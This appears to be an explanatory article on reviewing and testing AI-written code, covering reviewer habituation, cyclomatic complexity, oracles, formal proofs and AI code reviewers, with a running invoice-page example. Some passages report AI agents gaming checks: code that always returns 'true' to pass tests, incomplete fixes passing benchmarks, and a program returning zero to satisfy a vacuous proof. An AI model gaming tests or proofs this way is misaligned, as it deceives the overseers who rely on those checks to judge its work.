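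Reviewers looked at labelled passages for longer. On one complex 25-line passage, they spent about 15 extra seconds, an increase of 60%. But their eyes jumped the same distance across the code as before, which suggests they were not reading more closely, although many said they were. The files contained planted faults, but Khojah and colleagues did not score whether anyone found them.

Reviewers who trusted AI more tended to check style and consistency, while those who trusted it less tended to check the logic. In the survey for *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), 64.9% of reviewers said they initially trusted AI-written pull requests less than human-written ones, and 10.9% trusted them more. Experienced reviewers were about as wary as others.

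### How reviewers treat agents on GitHub

This wariness may wear off. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests in open-source projects, mostly during the first seven months of 2025. Approvals rose from 30.1% of reviews in the earlier half of each person's history to 36.8% in the later half. The average number of comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 per review in people's earliest reviews to 0.79 in their latest.

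Yu and colleagues think reviewers probably got used to approving the agents' code and inspected it less. Approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers hadn't become more lenient with everyone. But reviewers who read just as carefully would also approve more and comment less if the agents' code had improved. The researchers didn't measure whether it had, and the companies behind the agents updated them that year.

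Approval followed each reviewer's own experience more closely than the date, which favours habituation over better agents alone as the explanation. However, experience and date are hard to separate because everyone gains experience as time passes. The median time between the opening of a pull request and its review also rose, from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but this includes the time before a reviewer picked it up.

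Agarwal and colleagues found a drop in unreviewed merges, which looks like the opposite trend. Both trends could be real if more changes get a review but each review is lighter. The comparison with human-written code also depends on whether the developer who ran the agent counts as a reviewer or as the author. Independent review is more common for agents' pull requests than for human ones in the first case, and less common in the second.

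*AI Code in the Wild* (2025) examined changes to 1,000 leading GitHub projects and found that defects introduced by AI lasted longer and spread to more files where review was shallow. Projects with shallow review may also have other weaknesses that contributed to this.

Reviewers don't seem to comment more harshly when an agent's code has design problems. *More Code, Less Reuse* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined one such problem, duplication, in 617 pull requests to one project. The researchers compared each new function with the project's existing functions and recorded the closest match in meaning for each pull request. The average similarity score was 0.29 for agents and 0.15 for people, which suggests that agents more often reimplemented something that already existed.

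The researchers also ran an emotion-detection program on review comments from a wider set of 3,858 Python pull requests. Comments on agents' work were more often neutral or joyful, and less often angry or disgusted. Huang and colleagues suspect that plausible code makes reviewers less vigilant, but reviewers may also see no point in getting angry at a program. The study didn't check whether they had noticed the duplication. Duplicated code matters for security because a developer who fixes a flaw in one copy may not know about the other.

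Reviewers seem more cautious when a pull request is openly about security. Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Age of AI Teammates*, identified 1,293 such pull requests by agents, such as those repairing vulnerabilities or adding login features. These pull requests drew more than twice as many comments as other agent-written changes, and reviewers merged 61.5% of them, compared with 77.3% of the rest. The gap in merge rates is much smaller for most individual agents.

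| Agent | Security changes merged | Other changes merged |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 86.6% | 85.8% |
| Cursor | 76.5% | 74.5% |
| Claude Code | 58.6% | 73.6% |
| Devin | 52.1% | 55.8% |
| Copilot | 49.6% | 55.5% |
| All five | 61.5% | 77.3% |

Codex opened about two-thirds of all the pull requests but only about a fifth of the security ones. Because projects merged most of its work, it raised the average merge rate far more for ordinary changes than for security changes. Siddiq and colleagues also found a gap of 6.8 percentage points among pull requests with long descriptions, but no significant gap among those with short or medium ones.

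None of this shows how many vulnerabilities reviewers found. A change counted as security-related only if security was its main purpose, so the shop's invoice page would have counted as unrelated to security. Reviewers may closely examine a change called "Fix login vulnerability" and still miss a vulnerability in one called "Add invoice downloads."

### Why shallow review might feed on itself

Agarwal and colleagues built a causal map from practitioners' writing that may explain these patterns. It separates three things that people often treat as one: how much attention a reviewer gives a change, how quickly the reviewer works, and how many problems the reviewer finds. A reviewer can get faster by becoming more skilled or by paying less attention, and review times don't show which has happened.

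According to the theory, a heavy workload leaves less time for each change and tires reviewers, who then lose the motivation to review well. Reviewers become more sceptical when they notice that an agent's output varies from one run to the next, and this scepticism can counteract the effect of polished code.

If nobody can explain the agent's design, the reviewer has to spend time reconstructing its purpose. Even a careful reviewer may then misjudge the code, since it's hard to tell whether code does the right thing without knowing what it was supposed to do.

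The effects can build up. Suppose a colleague skims the code for the shop's invoice page in January and approves it, missing that one function returns any customer's invoice. In June an agent reuses that function for a refunds page, and the colleague, still unaware of the flaw, approves that page too. Reviewers who skim also get less practice at spotting faults, and those who spend their days reviewing write less code, so the skills they need for reviewing fade.

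Agarwal and colleagues describe the theory as proposed, not validated, but its claims are testable. To test the claim about load, researchers could plant the same flaw in the last pull request of a short queue and of a long one. To test the claim about intent, they could explain the design to some reviewers but not others.

The experiments support parts of the theory. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* were confident in faulty code that passed its tests, which fits the claim about plausible code. The eye-tracking results only partly fit the claim about scepticism, since reviewers looked longer at code they thought a model had written but didn't scan it more closely. The predicted loss of skill would probably take years to show up, and none of the studies described here followed reviewers for that long.

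### Experts who missed a rule they knew

In 2025 the internet company Cloudflare published a library for OAuth, a standard that lets people give an app access to their account on another service without sharing their password. Anthropic's Claude had written most of the library. Kenton Varda, the engineer who led the work, said in the project's README that security experts familiar with the relevant standards had reviewed every line.

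Cloudflare disclosed two vulnerabilities in the library that May, CVE-2025-4143 and CVE-2025-4144. When a user approves an app, an OAuth server sends the user's browser back to the app with a one-time code, which the app exchanges for access. The server must first check that the app has registered the return address, or an attacker can direct the code to another site. Cloudflare's library checked the address only later, during the exchange. On services that automatically approved apps a user had approved before, an attacker who lured the user to a malicious page could potentially impersonate them. The other flaw let an attacker bypass PKCE, a safeguard that makes an app prove it started the login.

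Checking the return address is a basic rule of OAuth. In the advisory, the library's author said he had known the rule and thought about it a lot while designing the library, but had somehow forgotten to make sure the check was in the code. Perhaps he missed the flaw because reading code draws attention to the lines that are present, and this flaw was a missing check.

The case shows that expert review of every line can miss a serious flaw, but not what share of flaws review catches. Cloudflare's engineers made many improvements to Claude's first output, and an unreviewed version might have had many more vulnerabilities, but nobody has published a count of the ones they removed. Nobody built the same library by hand for comparison, and human programmers also forget this check, which is why the OAuth standards warn about it.

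### What to read first

A reviewer who reads a few hundred lines an hour can't read every change closely, so it helps to start where a mistake would be most dangerous and tools are least likely to find it. For the shop's invoice page, a security reviewer could work down this list.

| What to read | Question to ask | What tools can do |
|---|---|---|
| Access checks | Which line confirms that the invoice belongs to this customer? | Little, unless somebody has written the rule down |
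| Input handling | Where does the invoice number from the web address end up? | Static analysis finds many common mistakes |
| Secrets and private data | What do the page, its error messages and its logs reveal? | Scanners recognise many passwords and keys |
| Dependencies | Does each new package exist, and is it the one the developer meant? | Scanners flag packages with known vulnerabilities |

To find a missing access check, the reviewer should write down who may do what before opening the code, then look for the line that enforces each rule. No experiment has tested this order, but it fits the evidence that agents often get access rules wrong.

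To check input handling, the reviewer traces each value that comes from outside the program to every place the program uses it, such as a database query, a web page or a log. Veracode's results suggest spending more of this time on pages and logs than on database queries, which models usually write safely.

Passwords and keys left in the code need less human attention. Reviewers can better spend that time looking for private data that a page or log reveals, like the logged password that almost every uninstructed reviewer missed. It's unclear whether agents leave passwords and keys in code more often than people do. GitGuardian's figures for Claude Code suggest they do, but *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) found them in 0.9% of agents' pull requests and 2.2% of human ones. Checking the names of new packages is quick because they usually take up only a few lines in a settings file.

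Of the aids to review, explicitly asking reviewers to look for security problems has the best evidence. It takes almost no effort, and a team could put the request in its pull request template, though reviewers might eventually stop noticing it. Developers also found improper input handling more often when the code made a possible attack visible, so a reviewer could try to describe how an attacker would misuse each new page. Showing reviewers what they missed may also help, since results improved between the two halves of *Looks Fine to Me*. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and rechecking long runs of approvals by one person, but they tested neither measure.

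Another option is to attach the prompt to the code. In the eye-tracking experiment, 14 of the 32 reviewers used the prompts they saw, some to understand the code and others as a list of requirements to check it against. Nobody measured whether this helped them find faults. Comparing the code with the prompt can only show that the agent left out something its user asked for. The developer who requested the invoice page never mentioned ownership, so a reviewer who compared the page with the prompt would find nothing wrong.

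## How much testing does a system need, and can tests replace reading?

A test needs a person's attention only when it is written and when it fails. Otherwise a server runs it unattended, so teams that want to read less code plan to test more of it. A common rule of thumb is that testing effort should be proportional to the system's complexity, which requires a way to measure complexity.

### Counting the paths through a function

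The best-known measure comes from *A Complexity Measure* (McCabe, 1976). McCabe wanted a better guide to testing than the length of a program, which IBM limited to 50 lines at the time. A program of 25 "if" statements in a row fits that limit but can have 33.5 million paths from start to finish, and nobody would test more than a tiny share of them.

McCabe drew each function as a diagram. A node is a block of code that runs straight through, and an edge is a possible step from one block to the next. For one function,

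*cyclomatic complexity = edges − nodes + 2.*

Suppose the shop's checkout offers ten discounts and decides separately whether the customer gets each one. The diagram has 21 nodes, made up of ten decisions, ten steps that subtract a discount and one exit. It has 30 edges, because two leave each decision and one leaves each discount step. The complexity is 30 − 21 + 2 = 11. For ordinary code, it's quicker to count the decisions and add one.

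A basis set for the checkout also has eleven tests. Their paths can be added and subtracted to produce every other path through the code. One basis set tests a customer with no discounts and ten customers with one discount each. But ten decisions allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 paths, and in the other 1,013 the customer gets two or more discounts. If the student and clearance discounts together push the price below zero, all eleven tests still pass.

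*Structured Testing* (Watson and McCabe, 1996) recommends running at least a basis set for important code, so that the amount of testing is proportional to the code's complexity. Its example shows how this catches mistakes that weaker targets miss. A function should count the letter C in any text that begins with A, but it counts the letter B by mistake. The inputs "X" and "ABCX" run every line and take every branch both ways, yet both give the right answer, because "ABCX" has one B and one C. The function has a complexity of 5, so a basis set needs three more tests. Two of these, "AB" and "AC", expose the mistake.

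Complexity also gives a rough idea of where the mistakes are. McCabe measured the complexity of 24 subroutines from a graphics system and found scores as high as 64, compared with his suggested limit of 10. The project's staff then told him they had picked those subroutines because they were troublesome, and their ranking by reliability closely matched his ranking by complexity.

The shop's insecure invoice function would be at the bottom of any such ranking. It contains no decisions of its own, so its complexity is 1, and a single test runs all of it. The secure version also scores 1, because the ownership check is part of the database query. Watson and McCabe acknowledge that tests based on code may not reveal that the code leaves out a requirement.

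### Why larger systems need more than proportional testing

To score a whole program, McCabe added up the scores of its functions. A system with twice as many similar functions therefore gets twice the score and, under the rule, twice the tests. The number of ways in which its parts could affect one another grows faster. Among *n* components,

*possible pairs = n(n − 1)/2.*

The table assumes that a team writes 20 tests for each component.

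| Components | Tests | Possible pairs | Tests per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 200 | 45 | 4.4 |
| 50 | 1,000 | 1,225 | 0.8 |
| 200 | 4,000 | 19,900 | 0.2 |

This is the worst case, since most components in a well-designed system never interact. If each one interacts with at most five others, 200 components have at most 500 interacting pairs, and that limit grows only in proportion to the number of components. Pennarun's advice to build small components with clear agreements between them has this advantage. The advantage disappears when an agent connects a new feature to whatever code is handy, or when two components that seem separate change the same customer records.

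### Matching the tests to the harm

The discount calculation is more complex than many login pages, but a mistake in a login page could do far more damage. Aviation regulators therefore use a second scale, the worst harm a fault could cause. DO-178C, the main standard for airliner software, requires more thorough testing as that harm increases.

| Level | Worst effect of a fault | What the tests must cover |
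|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, such as the loss of the aircraft | Every condition, with proof that it can change the decision by itself |
| B | Hazardous, such as serious injuries to a few people | Every decision, both ways |
| C | Major, such as a much heavier workload for the crew | Every statement |
| D | Minor | The main requirements, with no target for code coverage |
| E | None | Nothing |

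The requirement for level A is called modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC. Suppose the software unlocks a door if the aircraft is on the ground and the cabin pressure is normal. Two tests can cover both outcomes, unlocked and locked. MC/DC requires three: both conditions true, only the first false, and only the second false. The third test would catch a program that ignores cabin pressure.

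DO-178C resembles risk-tiered review, but it also requires engineers to derive tests from written requirements and then measure how much of the code those tests run. If some code is never run, then a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the code shouldn't be there. If an agent instead reads its own code and writes tests to match, those tests will run nearly all of the code whether or not the code is right.

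Watson and McCabe want both reading and testing for software where lives are at stake. They want people to walk through the code along each basis path, then run several inputs on each path, including values right at the limits.

SQLite, a database engine built into most phones and web browsers, is an extreme case of thorough testing. Version 3.42.0, from 2023, had about 155,800 lines of code and 92 million lines of tests, or 590 times as much. The tests achieve full modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) for the core of the program, and the developers run about 248 million tests before each release. They say this effort probably wouldn't be worthwhile for a typical application.

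Even so, full coverage left SQLite open to hostile input. Fuzzers are programs that feed software odd inputs, and in 2014 a new kind appeared that learns which inputs reach new parts of the code. For a while, fuzzers found many problems in SQLite. The developers think full coverage makes it harder to guard against hostile input. It discourages programmers from adding protection against situations that should never arise, because no test can reach that code, and without the protection an attacker has more ways in. Fuzzing now takes up most of the developers' computing time for tests. They also work through a release checklist of about 200 items by hand, because a person sometimes spots a problem in the output of a test that passed.

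At SQLite's ratio of 590 lines of tests per line of code, an agent's 1,000-line change would need 590,000 lines of tests. An agent could write them, but a person reading 400 lines an hour would need 1,475 hours to read them.

### How a test knows the right answer

Every test needs an oracle, which is a way to determine whether a result is correct. Usually this is an expected value that somebody typed in, such as the price a customer should pay. Detecting crashes requires no expected value, because a crash is nearly always wrong. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with the harder case of logic bugs, in which software breaks an implicit rule about how it should work. These bugs rarely cause a failure that automatic tools can detect.

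If nobody wrote a rule down, there may be nothing to test the code against, and a change can break the rule without failing a test. For this reason, sarchertech objected to relying on tests. Attackers exploit the same gap. On the invoice page, for example, no test checked whether a customer could open another customer's invoice.

An oracle can also be wrong in the same way as the code. Suppose the shop's policy is that orders over $50 ship free. The agent takes this to mean $50 or more, writes the code that way, and adds a test to check that a $50 order ships free. The test passes despite the mistake. A colleague who wrote the test from the policy would probably have caught it.

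A test suite can lose most of its value if it shares the code's errors. For example, if tests written by someone else would catch 70% of misread requirements, but the agent repeats its misreading in its own tests 60% of the time, the agent's tests would catch 70% of the remaining 40%, or 28% overall. A second model might repeat fewer of the agent's mistakes, but it could still misread the same ambiguous sentence in the same way.

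Tests protect best when their expected answers come from a source independent of the code. SQLite's developers run 7.2 million queries through SQLite and rival databases such as PostgreSQL and Oracle, and check that all of them give the same answers. StrongDM's hidden scenarios are a weaker example because a language model still judges the results. A team that is only tidying up old code can check the new version's results against the old version's, but this doesn't work for new features, which have no earlier version.

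### How good are the tests that agents write?

*Vibe Coding* (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on building software by prompting a model and accepting its code unread. It describes models as reliable at generating code but weak at detecting faults. That fits the YAML case from Wu and colleagues, in which the agent's own checks missed a well-known attack.

Agents can do much better when given a good method. In *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues built an agent that works out general rules a piece of code should obey, then tests them on many inputs. It found bugs in NumPy, SciPy and Pandas, which are among the most heavily used Python packages, and the packages' developers have already fixed several of them. But the researchers checked the findings extensively by hand before reporting them.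 An agent can infer a rule the developers never intended, in which case the "bug" is a mistake in the test.

An agent can also pass tests without doing the job. StrongDM's agents did this openly by writing code that always returned "true." More often, perhaps, the agent does part of the job and the tests don't cover the rest. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* examined SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark related to the one Monperrus cited. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of its 731 public tasks are broken. Some have tests so strict that they reject correct solutions, and others have tests that cover too little, so an incomplete fix passes. Engineers judged that the tests covered too little in 9.4% of all tasks, while a review led by AI agents put the figure at 4.1%.

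The best models' pass rate on this benchmark had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passes 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of the solutions that passed those broken tasks may be good, but the score doesn't identify them.

### What maintainers thought of code that passed

In a study published in March 2026, METR compared tests with human judgement on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems that came from open-source projects and had been screened by people for unfair tests. Four active maintainers from three of the projects, scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, reviewed 296 pull requests by AI agents. They decided whether they would merge each one, without being told whether a person or a model had written it. The agents ran on five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

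Maintainers don't always agree with one another, or with their own past decisions. To allow for this, METR also had them review 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and they accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided the agents' acceptance rates by 68%, so a model whose changes maintainers accepted 34% of the time would score 50%.

After this adjustment, maintainers would still have rejected about half of the agents' changes that passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower when graded by maintainers' decisions than when graded by test results.

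The maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting changes. Some changes were poorly written, for example long-winded or inconsistent with the project's conventions. Some broke other parts of the program, and some didn't properly fix the problem. Later Claude models improved mostly in code quality, where GPT-5 was considerably weaker than Anthropic's models.

A team that never intends to read its code may not mind if it is long-winded, although duplicated or tangled code makes later changes riskier for agents too. A more serious objection to relying on tests is that changes can pass them without fixing the problem. This happened here even though the tests came from people who had worked on the real fix, not from the agents.

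The study probably overstates how often a current agent's work would fail. The newest model it tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is over a year old. Each agent had one attempt, while a human contributor would get comments and revise, and METR thinks better instructions could solve many of the quality problems. The maintainers also worked without the projects' usual automatic checks and may have recognised some of the human changes. But METR asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents, and the tasks were small, with human solutions changing about 17 lines on average.

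The gap between test results and maintainers' judgments seemed to widen by 9.6 points a year. The evidence for this trend is weak, because the estimate fell to 4.1 points a year, with a very large margin of error, when METR counted only models that were the best available when they were released.

### Stronger checks on one small function

Teams can do better than a handful of typed-in examples. Suppose the shop lets friends split the price of a gift, and an agent writes this function, with amounts in cents:

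```python
def split(total, people):
    share = total // people
    return [share] * people
```

The double slash divides and throws away the remainder. The agent's test splits 900 cents among three people, expects 300 each, and passes.

In property-based testing, the developer states a rule that should hold for every input, and a tool tries to break it with hundreds of generated ones. The rule here is that the shares add up to the total. The tool soon tries something like 1,000 cents among three people, gets three shares of 333, and reports that a cent is missing. It then looks for the simplest failure, such as one cent between two people. The developer didn't have to work out the right answer for any of these cases. The agent corrects the function:

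```python
def split(total, people):
    share, left_over = divmod(total, people)
    return [share + 1] * left_over + [share] * (people - left_over)
```

Now the friends pay 334, 333 and 333 cents.

A fuzzer needs no rule, since it mainly looks for crashes. It would soon test the function with a group of zero people, and the function would crash when it divided by zero. But it would have missed the lost cent, because the first version returned a wrong answer without crashing.

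Mutation testing checks the tests themselves. A tool plants a small fault in the code, reruns the tests and reports whether any fail. If it changes `share + 1` to `share`, the old test with 900 cents still passes, because nothing is left over. The developer then knows to add a test with an uneven split. SQLite's developers use mutation testing on every branch in their compiled program, one at a time. The tool can only alter existing code, so no planted fault in the invoice page would reveal that an ownership check is missing.

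A proof covers every input at once. The statement to prove is that the shares add up to the total whenever the total is zero or more and there is at least one person. Division guarantees that the total equals *people × share + left over*. The function returns *left over* shares that are one cent larger and *people − left over* ordinary ones, so their sum is

*left over × (share + 1) + (people − left over) × share = people × share + left over = total.*

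In a machine-checked proof, a program called a proof checker confirms each step. This argument covers every split, including the infinitely many that would remain untried after testing a billion.

The statement is still too weak. If a function charges the first friend the whole price and the others nothing, the shares still add up to the total, so the property-based test would pass and a proof checker would accept a proof that they add up. Somebody has to notice that the statement doesn't require a fair split, and add that no two shares may differ by more than a cent.

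### Proofs for real software

Until recently, proving code correct was too expensive for almost everyone. The standard example is seL4, the core of an operating system. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), proving its 8,700 lines of code correct took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof.

Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argued that AI would make proofs cheap enough for ordinary software, and said he would rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review it. Writing proofs suits language models unusually well because their mistakes do little harm, since the proof checker rejects an invalid proof and the model tries again.

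Within a year, much of this had happened. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a project with the company Theorem. The researchers automatically turned each library's existing fuzz tests into formal statements, which Claude then proved for the compiled programs. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, says the proofs total about 180 million lines. It adds that Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including one in the widely used library libexpat that let certain inputs overflow the program's memory.

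Claude proved that the programs finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the proofs cover 239 specific ways into the libraries, for inputs under 64 megabytes, on a mathematical model of a computer. This is narrower than proving the libraries correct. The seL4 team proved that its code does what its specification requires, which is a much stronger result, so its 20 person-years of work can't be compared directly with Claude's. A "no crash" statement is also easy to reuse, since it's the same for every library. But the invoice page would satisfy it even while showing customers one another's invoices.

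Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) proved in *AlphaProof Code* that the code behind the messaging app Signal has the main security properties its designers intended, such as keeping old messages secret if an attacker later steals a key. Agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof. The proof depends on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, which state the security properties and describe how the processor behaves. An agent wrote the specifications under human guidance.

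Reading 26,000 lines at 200 to 400 lines an hour would take 65 to 130 hours, and formal specifications are probably slower to read than code. That's a lot of time for a small company but very little for an app as widely used as Signal, especially since the description of the processor can be reused for other programs.

Trying to prove code correct is also a good way to find bugs. Andrews and Zhang (2026), in *Formalizing CPython*, had Claude Opus 5.5 translate parts of Python's main implementation into Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. After covering about 16% of the program, they had 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for bugs that can crash Python or corrupt its memory. Python has no precise written definition, so the agents had to spell out what each function does in unusual cases that the manual barely covers.

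### Who checks the statement?

A proof checker can itself have bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a flaw in Lean that made a bogus, very short proof of the theorem appear valid. Lean's developers have fixed the flaw. Such bugs are a much smaller worry than a valid proof of the wrong statement.

Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) show in *Verified but Vacuous* that a program can be "verified" without any check that its results are correct. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to rebuild an earlier system that writes programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in proof checker. On a standard set of short programming problems, the checker accepted 99.1% of the programs. But 94.7% of those included no guarantee about their results, so the checker had confirmed only properties such as that the program would finish. Only 1.9% referred to a separate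 specification of the task. The earlier system never asked the model for such guarantees, so this is a warning about the word "verified" more than about the model's ability.

Agents can get a useless program past a proof checker as easily as past a test. In an early version of the researchers' system, one program's only guarantee was that its result would be zero or more. The program always returned zero, so its proof was valid. The researchers then required every program to refer to the specification, but between 11% and 15% of the verified programs still failed hidden tests, depending on the set of problems. In most of those cases the specification had probably missed part of the task, though faulty tests or tools could also explain some of them.

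Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, say that as proofs get easier to produce, the hard part becomes deciding what to prove and how to model the system. They work for Runtime Verification, which sells help with those decisions, but the Dafny results support their claim. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about formal verification but isn't much reassured to hear that a system is formally verified, because people use the phrase for so many different things.

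Sometimes a good statement already exists. According to OpenNET, Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression program, follows its published standard. No published standard covers who may see the shop's invoices, but the developer could write "a customer may open an invoice only if it is theirs." That rule takes seconds to read and is enough for a property-based test with two invented customers. The test would have caught the original flaw. It would also fail once the shop lets a company's accountant open invoices for colleagues' orders, and someone who knows the business would then have to decide whether the code or the rule is wrong.

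## Can AI reviewers replace human ones?

A reviewer can notice that a rule is missing, which a test can't do. Many teams now use a language model for code review too. If the model finds as many dangerous flaws as a person would, a team can skip human review of most changes without releasing more of those flaws.

### How an AI reviewer works

An AI reviewer starts with the changed lines and collects related code, such as the functions they call. It then lists possible faults, discards the ones it can't support, and posts the rest as comments on the pull request. On the shop's invoice page, it might flag that this page, unlike every other, doesn't pass the customer's identity to the database. If it can run the program, it can log in as one test customer and request another's invoice.

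Sashiko, an open-source AI reviewer for the Linux kernel, reviews each change in nine stages. The first two examine what the change is for and whether the code matches its description. The next five look for specific faults, including memory errors, locking mistakes and security holes. The eighth merges duplicates and tries to prove or disprove each finding, and the ninth writes an email to the developers.

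The filtering in the eighth stage involves a trade-off, because a reviewer that reports every suspicion finds more bugs but wastes more of people's time. According to *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026), agents that found a large share of the defects in the CR-Bench benchmark were right in only about 5% of their comments. Longer instructions may not help, since *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) warns that elaborate prompts can make models criticise correct code more.

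How much these errors matter depends on what the team does with the comments. Some teams show them to a human reviewer. Others run the AI reviewer first so the author can fix simple faults before a colleague looks at the change. In both cases a person may still catch what the model missed, and the main drawback is the time people spend on false alarms. If the AI reviewer can approve a change by itself, as at Vercel and Meta for low-risk changes, every flaw it misses reaches users.

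Even the first two arrangements don't necessarily improve human review or reduce the workload. Kamalı and colleagues cite a study in which people reviewing with AI help raised more minor issues but no more serious ones, perhaps because the AI's comments drew their attention to easy problems. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (Gullstrand Heander, Borg and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work on a company that roughly doubled its output of pull requests with AI. Automated review overtook human review there, yet the load on each remaining human reviewer also doubled.

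### Correct comments and useful ones

The best accuracy figures come from companies that built their own reviewers. Gullstrand Heander and colleagues report results from two of these companies. ByteDance's system pairs a fault detector with a language model that acts as a filter, and 75% of its comments were correct. Ericsson used four agents, each of which examined one aspect of quality. Developers rated 96% of the agents' 206 findings correct and 69% of the correct ones important enough to fix, or about two-thirds of all findings.

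Neither figure accounts for the bugs the systems missed. A reviewer that comments rarely, and only on obvious problems, can have perfect precision and still miss nearly every bug.

*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) examined 278,790 review conversations from 300 GitHub projects up to November 2025. Developers adopted 16.6% of AI agents' suggestions, compared with 56.5% of people's. Of the conversations that agents started, 85% to 87% ended with the first comment. The agent suggestions that developers adopted increased the code's size and complexity more than adopted suggestions from people did.

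A low adoption rate doesn't prove that the ignored suggestions were wrong. A program is easier to ignore than a colleague, and these agents are at least a year old. But if developers ignore five suggestions out of six, they may also ignore one about a security hole. *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* covers 1.02 million pull requests in 207 projects and finds that agent involvement is associated with faster decisions but not with better reviews.

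### Patches that pass the tests but are wrong

In November 2026, *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested current models as the final check before a merge. The models reviewed 90 patches that agents had written for Django, a framework for building websites. All 90 had passed the tests of the benchmark they came from, but stricter tests and a later recheck of every label found 55 wrong and 35 correct. Each reviewer received the original bug report and the code, and could write and run its own tests. In the table, "effort" is a setting that lets users choose how much work the model does before it answers.

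| Reviewer and effort | Wrong patches accepted | Correct patches rejected | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, low | 37 of 55 | 2 of 35 | 4.4 cents |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 26 of 55 | 2 of 35 | 9.5 cents |
| Claude Opus 5.5, high | 25 of 55 | 2 of 35 | 12 cents |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, high | 27 of 55 | 3 of 35 | 4.7 cents |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, high | 28 of 55 | 4 of 35 | 0.8 cents |

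The reviewers seldom blocked good code, but even the best setting let through 45% of the wrong patches. If one in six incoming patches is wrong, which is about the rate for Django patches under the stricter tests, 83% are correct without review, compared with 91% of those that Opus accepts at medium effort.

The stricter tests may have been too strict, because for 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the bug report may not ask for the behaviour that the failing test checks. Accepting those patches could have been reasonable. The bug report clearly required the tested behaviour for only six patches, and Opus at medium effort accepted one of them. A single language model made these judgments about the bug reports, and six patches are too few to establish a catch rate.

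In 111 of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong patch, the model described the defect in its comments but still approved the patch. A person reading those comments could have stopped the merge, but a system that acts only on the final verdict would have missed the warning. The researchers, Shen and Zhang, have a commercial interest in the subject because they work at Trust My Bot, which makes a tool that runs an AI review before each change is merged.

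### Bugs that people had already missed

AI reviewers can be tested on Linux kernel bugs that human reviewers missed. When developers fix a kernel bug, they usually name the change that caused it, so researchers can give that change to a model to see if it finds the bug. According to its documentation, the AI reviewer Sashiko, using Gemini 3.1 Pro, found 53.6% of the bugs in a set of 1,000 such cases. Its developers estimate that its false alarm rate is "well within" 20%, based on limited manual checks.

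AI reviewers do less well in reports from everyday use. *Reproducer Synthesis for AI-Reported Bugs in the Linux Kernel* (Wu, Ni and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 21.2% of Sashiko's review emails get a reply, and cites a check of 48 discussions that found 16 incorrect reviews. Maintainers have to work out for themselves whether each reported bug can really happen. The researchers built a system that tries to write a short program to trigger the bug, and it succeeded for 49 of 100 recent reviews. Maintainers confirmed 69.4% of the reports that came with such a program, compared with 9.3% of those with text alone. Part of that gap comes from selection, because false reports are less likely to get a working program.

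*Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test of this kind that focuses on security flaws. It uses 265 cases from nine projects, including Firefox and the encryption library OpenSSL. In nearly all of them, the code change had introduced a vulnerability reported after the merge. Each agent saw the change, its description and the rest of the code, but was told nothing about the flaw. Another model graded the answers and gave credit only if the agent explained what caused the vulnerability.

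| Model | Vulnerabilities found | Average cost | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 78% | $3.20 | 12.6 min |
| GPT-6 sol | 76% | $0.60 | 3.3 min |
| GLM 5.3 | 75% | $4.99 | 20.8 min |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 74% | $0.44 | 1.4 min |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59% | $0.83 | 5.5 min |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 56% | $0.74 | 2.7 min |
| GPT-6 luna | 55% | $0.02 | 2.7 min |
| MiniMax M3 | 32% | $3.33 | 11.5 min |

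Newer models do much better. GPT-6 sol found 58 vulnerabilities that GPT-5.6 sol had missed, and missed only four that the older model had found. In about two-thirds of all misses, the agent had commented on the right file but identified the wrong mechanism. Such a comment might help a developer find the flaw, or it might prompt a repair that leaves the flaw in place. The agents found an average of 73% of memory errors but only 52% of logic errors, which are more like the invoice flaw.

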